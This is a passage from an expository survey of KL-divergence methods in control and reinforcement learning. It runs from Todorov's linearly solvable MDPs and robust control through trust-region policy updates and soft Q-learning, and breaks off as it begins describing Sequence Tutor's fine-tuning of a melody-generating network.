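The equation is linear for problems with a fixed end time, terminal states, or a long-run average cost. It isn't linear when future costs are discounted, as is common in reinforcement learning, because a discount factor $\alpha$ below 1 replaces $z$ on the right side with $z^\alpha$. Todorov found that the iteration still converged quickly in this case.

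### Shortest paths, machine repair and a car on a hill

To find shortest paths, Todorov uses a random walk on the graph as the passive dynamics and assigns a cost $\rho$ to each step taken before reaching the destination. Forcing a transition with passive probability $p$ has a KL cost of $-\log p$, so the KL cost of a step is bounded. As $\rho$ grows, the step costs dominate, and $v/\rho$ approaches the length of the shortest path. In the corridor, where the correct lengths are 1 and 2, $\rho=1$ gives 1.65 and 3.14, which round down to 1 and 3. With $\rho=10$, the values are 1.07 and 2.14, which round down to the correct lengths.

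Todorov tested the method on a map of internet routers from 2003, with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. With $\rho=40$, it recovered every path length exactly and ran about 5 times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the same problem. But $\rho$ can't be arbitrarily large, because the computer would round very small desirabilities to zero. The farthest router was 15 steps away, so its desirability was at most $e^{-600}$, about $10^{-261}$, and a much larger $\rho$ would make it too small to represent. Todorov had not thoroughly compared the method with dedicated shortest-path algorithms and only suspected that they would be slower.

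Penalizing each step by $\rho$ and each nat of KL divergence by 1 is equivalent to penalizing each step by 1 and each nat by $1/\rho$, so $\rho=40$ corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.025. The KL penalty makes the equation linear but here also distorts the solution, so the designer makes it as weak as numerical computation allows.

To handle ordinary MDPs with a list of actions, Todorov looks for state costs $q$ and passive dynamics $p$ that give each original action, treated as a choice of probabilities, its original cost. This usually means solving a small linear system for each state. The resulting passive dynamics need not describe how the system moves without control, since they are chosen only to make the costs match.

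In a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear and 50 time steps, the policy obtained this way performed 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy performed 64% worse. The method had no theoretical error bounds, so the evidence for it is empirical.

In the third test, a car in a valley had to park on the slope at low speed. As Todorov explains in the supplement to the 2009 paper, the cost was 5 per unit of time plus half the squared acceleration, and all methods used the same grid of 101 positions by 101 speeds. Power iteration needed about a tenth as many updates as policy iteration and a hundredth as many as value iteration, which applies the ordinary Bellman equation repeatedly. The resulting control laws performed identically. The count understates power iteration's advantage because it leaves out the minimizations that the two older methods require.

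### Z-learning

The linear equation also leads to a learning rule for cases where the controller does not know the passive dynamics or the costs. Each time the system moves from $x$ to $x'$ and incurs a state cost $q$, the learner updates its estimate:

$$\hat z(x)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\hat z(x)+\eta\,e^{-q}\,\hat z(x')$$

Todorov calls this method Z-learning, and its learning rate $\eta$ shrinks over time. The learner can estimate the optimal cost-to-go by observing the uncontrolled system, because the equation for $z$ averages only over passive transitions.

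The standard alternative, Q-learning, can also learn the optimal costs while following another policy, but it stores an estimate for every combination of state and action, and each update minimizes over actions. To compare the two methods, Todorov built pairs of grid worlds with identical optimal costs, one in the new class and one with ordinary actions. The methods learned equally fast on a small grid, and Z-learning was faster on a larger one. In Todorov's 2009 experiments, both did better when the learner acted on its current estimates instead of at random, and Z-learning still outperformed Q-learning.

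When Z-learning acts on its current estimates, its samples no longer come from the passive dynamics. The learner must then reweight them, which requires a model of the passive dynamics that it otherwise wouldn't need. The comparison also uses problems that already belong to the linear class.

### Combining controllers

If two functions solve the same linear equation, so does any weighted sum of them. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, uses this to build new controllers from old ones. Take several problems with the same passive dynamics and state costs but different final costs $g_k$, and suppose that a new problem has the final cost

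$$g(x)=-\log\sum_kw_k\,e^{-g_k(x)}$$

for some positive weights $w_k$. Its desirability is then $\sum_kw_kz_k(x)$, and its optimal controller is a mixture of the old ones:

$$u^*(\cdot\mid x)=\sum_km_k(x)\,u_k^*(\cdot\mid x),\qquad m_k(x)=\frac{w_kz_k(x)}{\sum_jw_jz_j(x)}$$

With equal weights, a controller whose desirability is 0.20 in the current state counts four times as much as one whose desirability is 0.05. The new final cost is close to the smallest of the old ones, so the mixture solves "reach A or reach B" but not "reach A and then B". It also does not apply if the problems have different state costs along the way.

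The demonstration used a model of a human arm with a shoulder and an elbow, which required about 20 million discrete states. The solver took around 30 iterations and less than two minutes. Combining the controllers for two targets produced a controller that chose a target based on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand off course. Todorov presents these results as preliminary.

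### What the method cannot represent

Todorov considers the most significant restriction to be that noise and control must be able to cause the same transitions. Dvijotham and Todorov describe this as interchangeability, meaning that anything the controller can achieve could also happen by chance, however rarely, and vice versa. A gust that pushes a car sideways violates this restriction because the engine cannot push the car sideways. In continuous problems, the restriction is the condition on noise and cost from path-integral control.

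The control cost is also higher where there is less noise, as in path-integral control. Forcing a transition that has probability one in two under the passive dynamics has a control cost of 0.69 nats, while forcing one with probability one in a thousand has a control cost of 6.9 nats. Raising the state costs can compensate, but only until $e^{-q}$ becomes too small for the computer to represent. Todorov saw the requirement that the control cost be a KL divergence as less serious, since he considered KL divergence a sensible measure of control energy.

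These conditions exclude many problems. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) points out that, for given dynamics and a given cost for each action, there may be no passive dynamics that reproduce those costs as a KL divergence.

Deterministic systems fit the linearly solvable class more easily. Dvijotham and Todorov show that, for these systems, problems in the class amount to sampling actions from a distribution, with a bonus for entropy. The minimum in the ordinary Bellman equation becomes a soft minimum, $-\log\sum e^{-(\cdot)}$, which approaches the hard minimum as the costs grow.

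### Control as Bayesian estimation

Estimation is the problem of working out the state of a system from noisy measurements. When Rudolf Kalman introduced the Kalman filter in 1960, he also showed that for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the equations for estimation match those for optimal control. Attempts to extend this duality to other systems had little success. In 2008, Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* explained why and gave a version that does extend.

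Kalman's version pairs the curvature of the cost-to-go $v$ with the covariance of the estimate. For costs to correspond to probabilities through $e^{-v}$, the curvature should instead match the inverse of the covariance. Kalman's pairing also transposes the dynamics matrix, an operation that isn't defined for nonlinear functions.

The general duality is easiest to see in a hidden Markov model, where a system moves through states that an observer cannot see and emits a measurement $y_t$ at each step. Let $r(x,t)$ be the probability of all measurements from time $t$ on, given state $x$ at time $t$. It satisfies the first equation below. The second is the linear Bellman equation for a problem with a fixed end time:

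$$r(x,t)=p(y_t\mid x)\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,r(x',t+1)$$

$$z(x,t)=e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,z(x',t+1)$$

The linear Bellman equation is the same as the backward recursion for Bayesian smoothing if $q(x)=-\log p(y_t\mid x)$. Smoothing estimates past states from the whole record of measurements. The passive dynamics correspond to the prior, and a state's cost corresponds to evidence against being in that state. The optimally controlled system's distribution over trajectories is then the Bayesian posterior given all the measurements.

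The coin's optimal bias can be derived from a hypothetical measurement that is certain to occur if the coin shows tails and has probability $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, if it shows heads. After this measurement, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 0.27. The controller gives future outcomes the probabilities that someone who had received this evidence would assign them. The Bayesian account of RLHF rests on the same correspondence.

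The duality covers very general estimation problems but only those control problems with a linear Bellman equation. Todorov conjectured that other control problems may have no estimation counterpart. Dvijotham and Todorov acknowledge that the identity behind the 2006 result had already been used to characterize Bayesian posteriors.

Todorov shows that the most likely trajectory of the optimally controlled system is the solution of a deterministic problem with step cost $q(x)-\log p(x'\mid x)$. Efficient methods for deterministic problems can therefore find this trajectory without computing $z$ for every state.

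### One divergence over whole trajectories

Kappen and colleagues put the divergence into the objective itself. With $p_0$ and $p_u$ again the distributions over whole trajectories without and with control, the total expected cost is

$$C(p_u)=\mathrm{KL}(p_u\parallel p_0)+\mathbb{E}_{p_u}\left[\sum_tq(x_t)\right]$$

The best distribution over trajectories is again an exponential reweighting of the uncontrolled one. Finding the next move requires computing one marginal probability of this distribution, which statisticians and physicists already had many methods for approximating. Path-integral control is the special case with Gaussian noise and continuous time. Kappen and colleagues named the whole class KL control, a term *Sequence Tutor* (2016) later adopted for fine-tuning sequence models.

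Approximation matters when the state has many parts. Ten robots on a grid of 400 squares have $400^{10}$, or about $10^{26}$, joint positions, far too many to store $z$ in a table. But without control the robots move independently, and only the cost links them. Methods such as belief propagation, which passes local summaries between neighbouring variables until the summaries stop changing, use this structure.

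The first test was to stack blocks on a ring of locations by moving one block to an adjacent location at each step. With 4 blocks on 4 locations, the solution could be calculated exactly. When the goal was to move a tower to the opposite side of the ring, the controller was equally likely to move the first block left or right. It then spread the blocks out, one per location, and rebuilt the tower at the goal. With 4 blocks, 6 locations and 11 steps, the exact method already needed about 15 gigabytes of memory.

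Belief propagation worked with 4 locations but often failed to converge with more. A slower method that handles overlapping groups of variables found a correct plan every time. With 40 blocks, 8 locations and no set goal, it took about an hour per time step and produced a plausible solution, though there was no exact solution to check it against.

The second test shows how the KL coefficient, here $\lambda$, affects cooperation. Hunters move on a grid, with a random walk as the passive dynamics. Each can catch a hare alone for a reward of 2, or two or more can catch a stag together for a reward of 10. In a small case with two hunters, they went for hares at $\lambda=10$ and for the stag at $\lambda=0.1$.

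Exponential reweighting explains the difference. A stag is worth 6 more than two hares. At $\lambda=10$ that advantage multiplies the odds by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, so the outcome still depends largely on the random walk's odds. At $\lambda=0.1$ it multiplies them by $e^{60}$. With more hunters on larger grids, the expected cost changed abruptly near $\lambda=1$, which Kappen and colleagues compare to a phase transition. When the penalty for departing from uncoordinated behaviour is large enough, the hunters don't coordinate, even if all of them would gain from it.

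### From passive dynamics to a default policy

Later work on linearly solvable MDPs often takes the reference from the agent's own behaviour. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, say that the theory most naturally describes something like a rocket, which needs no fuel to follow gravity but burns fuel to do anything else. They use the theory to model the brain, with a default policy in place of gravity and a KL term that penalises overriding that policy.

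Piray and Daw value the penalty because it reduces the computation needed for planning. A map of where the default policy leads remains valid when the goals change, so a brain that stores the map can plan for new goals with simple linear operations. In simulated decision trees with seven levels and random costs, a uniform default gave nearly optimal results. The penalty also biases choices towards the default, which they use to explain habits and slips of action.

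Machine-learning researchers also use this form. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the penalty as $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the next-state probabilities under the agent's policy and under a default policy. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds on linearly solvable MDPs because they are easier to solve.

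### A cost function that nobody doubts

All of this work, like Kappen's papers, assumes that the designer's state cost is correct. Dvijotham and Todorov say optimal control is attractive because one can write down a high-level cost function and leave the rest to numerical software. *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2017) likewise treats the state cost as specifying the learner's objective and the KL term as the cost of control.

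Some variants allow the cost to be unknown. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) reviews an online version in which the agent learns the true current cost only after acting.

In inverse optimal control, an observer infers costs from recorded behaviour. For linearly solvable problems this is a convex optimization, so any local minimum is also a global one. Todorov tested the method on the car-in-the-valley problem, using transitions generated by the optimal controller. The observer could not recover the cost-to-go for states where no recorded transition ended. The method assumes that the controller producing the data was optimal for its own costs, and does not test whether those costs were the right ones.

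## Relative entropy as protection against model error, price of information and limit on step size

Kappen and Todorov assumed that the model of the system and its cost function were correct. If a drone's designer has the wrong model of the wind, a controller built on that model will plan for the wrong drift. Robust control is a branch of control theory concerned with controllers that still work when the model is wrong. Around 2000, researchers in this field began to use relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence, to express how wrong a model might be. Others used it to describe a desired behaviour, to measure the effort of making a decision, or to stop a learning algorithm from changing its policy too fast. These uses share a formula but differ in who chooses the distribution and what the reference distribution represents.

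### An adversary with a budget

*Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) gives examples of model error, such as a resistor whose value is uncertain or a small capacitance that the model leaves out. To allow for such errors, an engineer defines a set of possible systems and looks for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over that set, as if an adversary picked the true system after seeing the controller. A larger set can make the mathematics easier, but the controller must then guard against systems that will never occur.

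Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, defined the set by a limit on relative entropy. Let $p$ be the nominal distribution of the noise and $q$ the true one, which the adversary chooses. In the form that Petersen gives, the adversary may pick any $q$ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\parallel p)\le d+\mathbb{E}_q\left[\tfrac12\sum_k\|z_k\|^2\right]$$

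The constant $d$ is a fixed allowance. The signal $z_k$ depends on the state and the control at step $k$, so the budget grows when the system moves or the controller acts. Distorted noise can then represent errors in the dynamics. For example, if a motor is stronger than the model assumes, the error is proportional to the command, so the budget has to grow with the command.

An identity then removes the adversary from the problem. If $C$ is the total cost,

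$$\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{C}\right]=\max_q\left(\mathbb{E}_q[C]-\mathrm{KL}(q\parallel p)\right)$$

The left side is a free energy, apart from sign conventions. The proof uses the same algebra as the penalized choice, with $C$ in place of the reward. The worst distribution therefore gives each outcome a probability proportional to its nominal probability times the exponential of its cost. If the adversary's penalty is β per nat, the maximum is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{C/\beta}]$.

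The adversary has a budget instead of a price, so Petersen uses a Lagrange multiplier to convert one into the other. In his example, the cost is $\frac12\eta^2$, where $\eta$ has a standard Gaussian distribution under the nominal model, and the budget is half a nat. Under the nominal model the expected cost is 0.5. The worst case is the smallest value, over all prices, of the penalized maximum plus the price times the budget:

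$$\min_{\beta>1}\tfrac12\left[\beta-\beta\log\left(1-\tfrac1\beta\right)\right]\approx1.573$$

An adversary who could only shift the mean would reach 1.0. The unrestricted adversary does more damage by leaving the mean at zero and raising the variance from 1 to about 3.15. At a price of 1 or less, the penalized maximum is infinite, because spreading the noise further adds more to the adversary's gain than to the penalty.

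The remaining problem, which engineers call risk-sensitive control, is to find the controller that minimizes the expected exponential of the cost under the nominal model. They already knew how to solve it for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, even when the controller receives only noisy measurements. Petersen considers this the main advantage of relative entropy. An earlier method, which bounded the average squared size of the disturbances, was tractable only when the controller could observe the full state. The limit therefore took this form partly because it made the problem tractable, as in Kappen's work, but here it was also meant from the start to protect against model error.

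Petersen tried the method on a system with two state variables over 500 time steps, with an uncertain parameter between −1 and 1. When the model was exactly right, the standard controller had a slightly lower cost than the robust one. Over the whole range of errors, the robust controller was much better.

### One formula for a controller and an adversary

Suppose an adversary controls Todorov's coin and wants heads, which has a cost of 1. At a price of 1 per nat, the adversary raises the probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.73. The expected cost minus the penalty is 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. Todorov's controller lowered the probability to 0.27, for a total of 0.38. Both move the coin by 0.11 nats, in opposite directions:

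$$\text{adversary: }\ \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{C/\beta}\right]\qquad\qquad\text{controller: }\ -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-C/\beta}\right]$$

Replacing β with −β turns one formula into the other. *Relative Entropy and Free Energy Dualities*, by Theodorou and Todorov, shows this with a parameter whose sign decides between minimizing and maximizing. The same formula works because both problems optimize over $q$, with an expected cost that is linear in $q$ and a divergence that penalizes moving away from $p$, so switching between minimizing and maximizing the cost changes only a sign.

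When β is large, the two values are close to the mean cost plus or minus the variance divided by 2β. For the coin, whose variance is 0.25, this gives 0.625 and 0.375. Variance hurts a designer who faces an adversary, because the adversary can make the bad outcomes more likely, and it helps a controller only if the controller can really shift the noise toward good outcomes.

*From information theoretic dualities to Path Integral and Kullback Leibler control*, by Theodorou, Dvijotham and Todorov, derives both path-integral control and linearly solvable MDPs from this relation. The derivation needs only a change of distribution and an inequality about averages of logarithms, not a Bellman equation. According to the paper, the earlier results behind these methods had been known for over 30 years, but nobody had used them to solve control problems.

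KL control uses the same formula as robust control, but that doesn't give it the same protection against model error. In robust control the penalty restrains the adversary, so a higher β means more trust in the model and less caution, whereas in KL control a higher β restrains the controller. Petersen's guarantee also concerns errors in the dynamics and assumes that the engineer knows the cost function, so it does not cover a policy that maximizes a mistaken reward under a penalty for leaving a reference.

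*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* combines the controller and the adversary in one game. The controller proposes a distribution for the next state, and its penalty is a Rényi divergence from the passive dynamics, part of a family that includes KL. The adversary then replaces the proposal with another distribution, with a penalty of $1/\alpha$ per nat of KL divergence from the controller's proposal. The Bellman equation can still be made linear.

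At the solution, the controller multiplies each passive probability by $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the cost-to-go of the next state, and the adversary multiplies the result by $e^{\alpha v}$. If α is below 1, the system moves towards lower costs. If α is above 1, the adversary is stronger and the system moves towards higher costs. If α is exactly 1, the two factors cancel and the system follows its passive probabilities.

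### Models that data can hardly tell apart

The economists Hansen and Sargent, in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), applied robust control to decisions by people who doubt their own model of the economy. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues developed the theory in continuous time in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004). The decision maker has one fully specified model, which they call the approximating model, and considers other models near it. A "malevolent agent" chooses among these models, as a device for finding out how badly a decision rule could perform.

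Relative entropy suits this purpose because it is an expected log likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly data support one model over another. A coin that lands heads 73% of the time has a divergence of 0.11 nats per toss from a fair coin. After 20 tosses of the biased coin, the evidence against fairness averages about 2.2 nats, or odds of roughly nine to one. A decision maker who has seen only a few tosses can't rule out the bias. Hansen and colleagues describe earlier work that used this idea to calibrate how much fear of model error is plausible.

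For a system driven by continuous Gaussian noise, a finite divergence allows the malevolent agent to change the drift but not the size of the noise. In one dimension, let $U$ be the immediate payoff, $c$ the decision, $\mu$ the drift, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\delta$ the discount rate. The agent adds a drift $\sigma h$ at a penalty of $\frac\theta2h^2$:

$$\delta V=\max_c\min_h\left\{U+\tfrac\theta2h^2+(\mu+\sigma h)V'+\tfrac12\sigma^2V''\right\}$$

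The worst distortion is $h=-\sigma V'/\theta$, which pushes the state towards lower value. Substituting it back leaves the term $-\sigma^2(V')^2/2\theta$. Kappen's control problem also yields a squared gradient, because the controller there adds a drift with a quadratic penalty. Kappen's drift lowers the designer's cost, while the worst-case drift here lowers the decision maker's payoff.

The 2004 paper shows that adding the malevolent agent leads to the same behaviour as making the decision maker more averse to risk, or as keeping the original preferences and distorting the beliefs in a particular pessimistic way. The penalty θ and a limit on total discounted entropy are also interchangeable, with θ as the multiplier on the limit. Hansen and colleagues value these equivalences because some versions are easier to solve and others are easier to interpret.

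### A desired distribution and the cost of deciding

A designer can also use the divergence to state the goal itself. Miroslav Kárný's method, in *Towards fully probabilistic control design* (1996), starts from an ideal joint distribution over states and actions instead of a separate cost function. The controller minimizes the divergence of the system's actual behaviour from that ideal. For a single decision, the solution is

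$$c^*(a)\propto c_I(a)\,\exp\left[-\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot\mid a)\parallel p_I(\cdot\mid a)\right)\right]$$

Here $c_I$ gives the ideal probabilities of the actions $a$, and $p$ and $p_I$ give the actual and ideal distributions of the results.

Suppose that, ideally, a heating controller would keep a room comfortable 90% of the time and use its two settings equally often. The high setting makes the room comfortable 80% of the time, a divergence of 0.04 nats from the ideal. The low setting does so 40% of the time, a divergence of 0.75 nats. The formula gives the high setting a probability of 0.67. The controller still uses the low setting a third of the time because the ideal is to use both equally often.

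The example also shows a difficulty with using distributions as goals. A third setting that always made the room comfortable would have a divergence of 0.11 nats, which is higher than that of the setting that fails 20% of the time. A designer who wants as much comfort as possible has to build that preference into the ideal distribution.

KL-penalized reward constructs such an ideal indirectly. Maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{r/\beta}$, after rescaling, as shown earlier for a single choice. The designer therefore sets this target by writing down a reward and a reference, whereas Kárný's designer specifies the target itself and needs no β.

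In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013), Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun interpret the KL penalty as the effort of thinking. They study bounded rationality, or how agents with limited time and computing power make decisions. An agent starts with a prior distribution over its options and can improve on it by processing information. The effort this takes is proportional to the KL divergence of the new distribution from the prior.

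If the reference policy makes eight options equally likely, a policy that always chooses the best one has a divergence from it of log 8, which is 2.08 nats or three bits, the information in three yes-or-no questions. The reference here is a habit or a first guess and is not presumed safe. Piray and Daw's account of planning in the brain, where a default policy saves computation, is related.

However, the KL divergence is only a rough measure of effort. In this example, an agent that draws options at random until it finds the best one would need eight draws on average. With 64 options it would need 64 draws, but the divergence would only double, from 2.08 to 4.16 nats. How well the penalty represents the effort of choosing depends on the procedure the agent uses.

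### When the reference moves with the policy

Reinforcement-learning researchers had a more practical reason to limit divergence. An algorithm uses data collected by its current policy to estimate which actions are good. If an update changes the policy a lot, the new policy may visit states with little data, where the estimates may be badly wrong.

In *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2010), Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün limit the divergence of the new distribution over states and actions from the distribution in the observed data. They wanted to avoid losing information from earlier experience, which could make learning settle too early on a poor policy. The solution reweights the data distribution exponentially, and the limit determines the temperature.

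In 2015, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO) applied a related limit to neural-network policies. Its theory guarantees improvement if each update maximizes an estimated gain minus a sufficiently large KL penalty. The coefficient from the theory would make the steps very small, so the algorithm limits the average divergence instead. TRPO puts the old policy first in the divergence, the opposite order from the usual RLHF penalty.

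Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, replaced TRPO's constrained step with simpler updates. Its best-known version clips the probability ratio between the new and old policies in the objective, which removes the incentive to move the ratio outside a narrow range. Another version uses an adaptive KL penalty. After each update, the algorithm measures the divergence from the previous policy, then doubles the penalty coefficient β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times a target and halves it if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. The clipped version did better in the 2017 experiments on simulated control tasks.

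All these methods then repeat the update with the new policy as the reference. For a single choice with a fixed price β, the policy after $n$ exact updates is

$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

When each update is penalized for diverging from the previous policy, $n$ updates give the same result as a single update from the starting policy with a penalty weight of $\beta/n$. On Todorov's coin at β = 1, the probability of heads falls from 0.50 to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05 over the first three updates, and after ten it is one in 22,000. If the fair coin remained the reference throughout, the probability would stay at 0.27 however long training lasted.

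Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, prove a general version for sequential problems with a finite horizon. With $C(\pi)$ the expected cost of a policy and $\hat\pi$ any policy one wants to compare with, the average cost over $N$ updates satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}C(\pi_n)\le C(\hat\pi)+\frac{\beta}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\parallel\pi_0)$$

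where the divergence is between distributions over whole trajectories. The starting policy appears only in the last term, which shrinks as $N$ grows. On the coin, the policy that always gives tails has a cost of zero and a divergence of 0.69 nats from the start. The bound on the average cost over ten updates is therefore 0.069, and the actual average is 0.046.

Rawlik and colleagues conclude that the expected cost converges to the unpenalized optimum if the starting policy gives every action some probability. As with a fixed reference, an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and in the single-choice case equally good outcomes keep their original odds. Otherwise the starting policy affects how long learning takes but not the final result. These results assume exact updates, and a real training run can stop early or get stuck.

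Limiting each update doesn't prevent a large total change. For a Gaussian with variance 1, an update of 0.01 nats moves the mean by about 0.14. If 100 such updates all go in the same direction, the mean moves by 14.1. The divergence from the starting distribution is then 100 nats, although the divergences of the individual updates add up to only 1 nat, because divergence grows with the square of the distance. A reference that moves with each update therefore limits only the speed of change, and penalizing the total distance requires a fixed reference.

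Rawlik and colleagues turned their iteration into a learning rule called Ψ-learning. The learner stores a number $\Psi(x,a)$ for each state and action and chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\Psi}$. After an action with cost $c$ moves the system from $x$ to $x'$, the learner updates

$$\Psi(x,a)\leftarrow\Psi(x,a)+\eta\left[-\frac c\beta+\gamma\bar\Psi(x')-\bar\Psi(x)\right],\qquad\bar\Psi(x)=\log\sum_ae^{\Psi(x,a)}$$

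where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Each update adds to the old value, so evidence against an inferior action accumulates and its Ψ falls without limit. In Q-learning, by contrast, the estimate for an inferior action settles at that action's expected cost. The accumulation is how Ψ-learning gradually abandons its starting policy.

### Charging for actions in a random world

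Todorov's controller is penalized for changing the probabilities of next states. Most reinforcement-learning methods penalize changes in the probabilities of actions, because the agent doesn't control what happens after it acts. The two penalties are the same if each action leads to one certain next state and different actions lead to different next states. If the next states are random, the two penalties lead to different policies.

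Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a certain cost of 1 and a gamble that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. The reference picks each action half the time and β is 1. The expected cost of the gamble is 5, so an agent that pays only for changing its action probabilities gambles about 2% of the time. Treating the whole chain of events as one distribution to reweight gives a different answer. The gamble's effective cost is then

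$$-\log\left(\tfrac12e^{0}+\tfrac12e^{-10}\right)\approx0.69$$

and the agent gambles 58% of the time. The figure of 0.69 is nearly the KL price of forcing a fair coin to land on the good side. The calculation assumes that the agent can buy good luck.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the mistake to the Bayesian version of control, which treats success as already observed and infers which actions preceded it. Given that success, it also follows that chance events probably went well. If we learn that a lottery player became rich, we can infer that the ticket won, but buying a ticket doesn't make it win. Levine warns that the resulting policies can take extreme risks for a small chance of high reward.

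The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the action probabilities vary. In the divergence between whole trajectories, the environment's terms then cancel, which leaves the expected sum of the divergences between action probabilities. The soft Bellman equation for the cost-to-go becomes

$$v(x)=-\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\exp\left(-\frac{c(x,a)+\mathbb{E}_{x'\mid x,a}[v(x')]}{\beta}\right)$$

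Now try the change of variable that worked before, $z=e^{-v/\beta}$:

$$z(x)=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,a)/\beta}\,\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{x'\mid x,a}[\log z(x')]\right)$$

The last factor is a geometric mean of the desirabilities, but the equation would be linear only if it were the ordinary average. For the gamble, the ordinary average is 0.50 and the geometric mean is 0.007. The two are equal only if $z$ is the same for every possible result, which is always true when there is only one. Treating chance correctly therefore means giving up the linear equation that made KL control attractive. The exponential formula for the policy still holds, with the expected future cost inside the exponent.

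A language model writing a single response avoids this problem because the token it chooses determines the next state. When a user or a software tool supplies part of the text, chance events outside the model's control also affect the next state, and the distinction matters again.

Rawlik and colleagues found a related gap in discrete-time KL control. Suppose the next state is the control plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the state cost is half the squared state. Exponentially reweighting the uncontrolled distribution gives a Gaussian with variance ½. The controller can shift the mean but can't reduce the variance, so no control achieves this distribution. Rawlik and colleagues dispute earlier claims that the reweighted distribution solves the discrete-time problem as it does the continuous-time one.

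*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) raises a different objection to the Bayesian reading. In reinforcement learning the agent doesn't know the system it controls, so it must act partly to learn about that system. The paper contrasts the method Levine describes with Thompson sampling, which draws a possible system from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. Reweighting actions by reward adds randomness to behaviour but doesn't direct exploration towards what the agent is uncertain about.

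### Noisy estimates and a falling price

In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), Roy Fox, Ari Pakman and Naftali Tishby used a KL penalty to counter Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values. Q-learning takes the highest of several estimated values, which tends to be one with a positive error. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5.

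G-learning penalizes divergence from a fixed prior policy and replaces the hard maximum with a soft one. With a uniform prior, the average estimate in this example falls from 0.5 to 0.22 at β = 1 and to 0.025 at β = 10. Here the penalty protects the learner from errors in its own estimates. The reward itself is correct, and more data will remove the errors.

A permanent penalty would keep the policy away from the optimum even after the estimates had become accurate. G-learning therefore reduces the penalty's weight as learning proceeds, so that the prior policy, which stays fixed, has a strong influence early on and little at the end. Researchers soon tried both Ψ-learning and G-learning on models that generate sequences.

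John Schulman, Xi Chen and Pieter Abbeel kept the price constant in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017). Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action and derives a policy from the estimates. With a KL penalty, a set of action values $Q$ determines a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{Q/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives

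$$Q(x,a)=V(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}$$

where $V(x)$ is the soft value of the state. A change in $Q$ is therefore a change in the policy together with a change in $V$. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel prove that the soft Q-learning update matches a policy-gradient update combined with an update of the value estimate. Without a penalty the correspondence breaks down, because the action values then determine only which action is best. With one, the log ratio between policy and reference, multiplied by β, tells how much better an action is than the soft value of its state.

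## KL control for music, molecules and dialogue, 2016 to 2019

In the original versions of Ψ-learning and G-learning, the reference was the learner's previous policy or a uniform choice among actions, neither of which had particular merit. In 2016, researchers at Google Brain had a reference they wanted to keep, a neural network that had learned from real songs to compose melodies. In *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained this network to follow rules of composition and penalized it for moving away from what it had learned. The revised paper, *Sequence Tutor*, appeared at ICML in 2017 and added a second application, generating drug-like molecules.

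Jaques and colleagues borrowed explicitly from control theory, citing Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik and deriving their objective from the Bayesian version of control. Dymetman's remark that language-model researchers largely rediscovered the control results independently does not apply to this branch of the work.

### A trained network as the reference

The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps information about earlier items in memory cells. It learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next event in a single-line melody. Each step lasts a sixteenth of a bar and contains one of 38 possible events: the start of a note at one of 36 pitches, the end of a note, or no change. On validation data, it predicted the next event correctly 92% of the time.

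The melodies it composed were much worse than this figure suggests. In a sample of 100,000 melodies, 63.3% of the notes belonged to an excessively long run of the same note. Magenta's *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), Jaques's blog post about the project, compares these melodies to the output of text generators of the time, which could spell but wandered from topic to topic. Training a network to predict one step at a time does little to teach it to plan a whole melody.

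Reinforcement learning can use any score, including one for a whole melody. Jaques and colleagues took their rules from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint. A melody should stay in key, start on the tonic (the home note of the key), follow a large leap with a movement back, and not repeat a note more than four times in a row. It also earns reward for motifs, which the researchers define as bars with at least three different notes. If $r_T$ is the reward from these rules and $p$ is the original network, the objective is

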